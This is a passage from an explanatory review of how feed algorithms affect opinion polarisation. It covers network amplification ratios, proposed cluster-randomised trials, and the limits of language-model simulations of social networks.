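2. If everyone gets the new feed, the gap does shrink by 0.2 in the first round.
3. In the next round, people also hear from contacts who have moved. This passes on (1 − w)(2h − 1) = 0.64 of the change, so the total reaches 0.2 + 0.128 = 0.328.
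4. The process repeats with ever smaller additions, and the total approaches 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56.

Changing everyone's feed therefore moves the gap about 2.8 times as far as the effect on one person suggests. The general ratio is

1 / [1 − (1 − w)(2h − 1)]

If this ratio applied to Facebook in 2020, an individual effect just below the 0.12 standard deviations that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out would correspond to 0.33 standard deviations across the whole population. The values of w and h are only illustrative, and the model describes opinions rather than dislike of the other party, so the calculation illustrates how large a population-wide effect could be consistent with the trial and does not estimate Facebook's actual effect.

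The ratio is smaller when the groups mix more. It is exactly 1 with even mixing, because changes on the two sides cancel in what people hear from others, and it falls below 1 if people hear mostly from the other side. The ratio also falls if people hold on to their innate opinions. If these receive a weight of 0.3, leaving 0.5 for other people, it drops from 2.8 to 1.7.

When a feed pushes everybody in the same direction, the ratio is 1/w, or 5 at w = 0.2, because conversation no longer holds opinions back. The feed has to reach most people to have this effect. If only a tenth of an evenly mixed population uses it, its users move 1.4 times as far as a single user would.

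In other models, the effect on one person can be the opposite of the effect on the population. In the earlier calculation with a 20% minority, Perra and Rocha's opinion-matched feed lowers a minority user's chance of switching sides from 80% to 60%, so someone testing the feed on minority users would conclude that it protects their opinion. But when everyone has the feed, the minority shrinks because the majority no longer sees the minority's posts.

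The people who write posts could also respond to a new ranking in ways that cancel or reverse its effect on readers. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, showing people 23% more hostile posts made them about 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party. Assuming the effect is proportional, a ranking that made individual readers one degree warmer would have no net effect if those writing posts responded by producing 9% more hostile ones.

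Researchers could measure the ratio directly by giving the new feed to 10% of users in some communities and 90% in others, then comparing the users who received it across the two groups. Any difference would come from the people around them. The communities would have to be fairly separate, and the study would need many of them, because each counts as little more than one observation.

### Simulations with language models

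Whole populations can also be simulated with language models. A language model plays each user, reading and writing posts, so the modeller does not have to state a formula for influence. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 100 users discussing remote work, mainly with small OpenAI models. They compared a network without recommendations with networks whose recommender either added permanent contacts or showed individual posts to additional users. Both kinds of recommender favoured users with similar contacts and, in some versions, similar opinions as well.

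Without recommendations, the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to +1 reached 0.64 after 200 steps. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, but they also led users to read more posts. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run after the same number of readings, the difference shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. They did not include a recommender that picked additional readers at random, so the study cannot separate the effect of reading similar people from the effect of having a wider audience. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarisation than moderate numbers, possibly because posts then reached people who disagreed with them.

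When users simulated by language models read a post from the other side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. In the Groningen experiment, only 7% to 9% of students moved away from their partner, even after the two had exchanged written arguments. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but if people resemble the students, the simulated users move away from opposing views far too often. With two of the three models, the simulated users also drifted in one direction on average, against remote work with DeepSeek and in favour of it with GPT-4.1-mini.

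*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that language models trained to be agreeable and safe often drift towards consensus and fail to reproduce the conflict on real platforms. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines how much the results depend on the descriptions of the simulated people, and attributes polarisation to how researchers construct these personas. The choice of model and prompt may therefore produce consensus or polarisation before the modeller adds any feed.

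In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100 users each, varying the users' personality traits. Populations with more varied personalities were more polarised when measured by the variance of their opinions, but less polarised when measured by who talked to whom, because they were less segregated into camps. A discussion topic with no political content helped show that one result was an artefact of how a particular language model answers questions.

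Bin Tareaf took the personality profiles for one set of simulations from published data on people, which makes the simulated users more realistic but does not test how they influence each other. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues did not compare their results with human behaviour, and call the realism of such simulations an open question. A useful check would be to show the same posts to people and to the language model, and compare how often their opinions move towards the author's, move away or stay the same. A harder check would be to simulate a feed trial and predict its outcome. The trial would have to be unpublished, since the model's training data may include reports of published ones.
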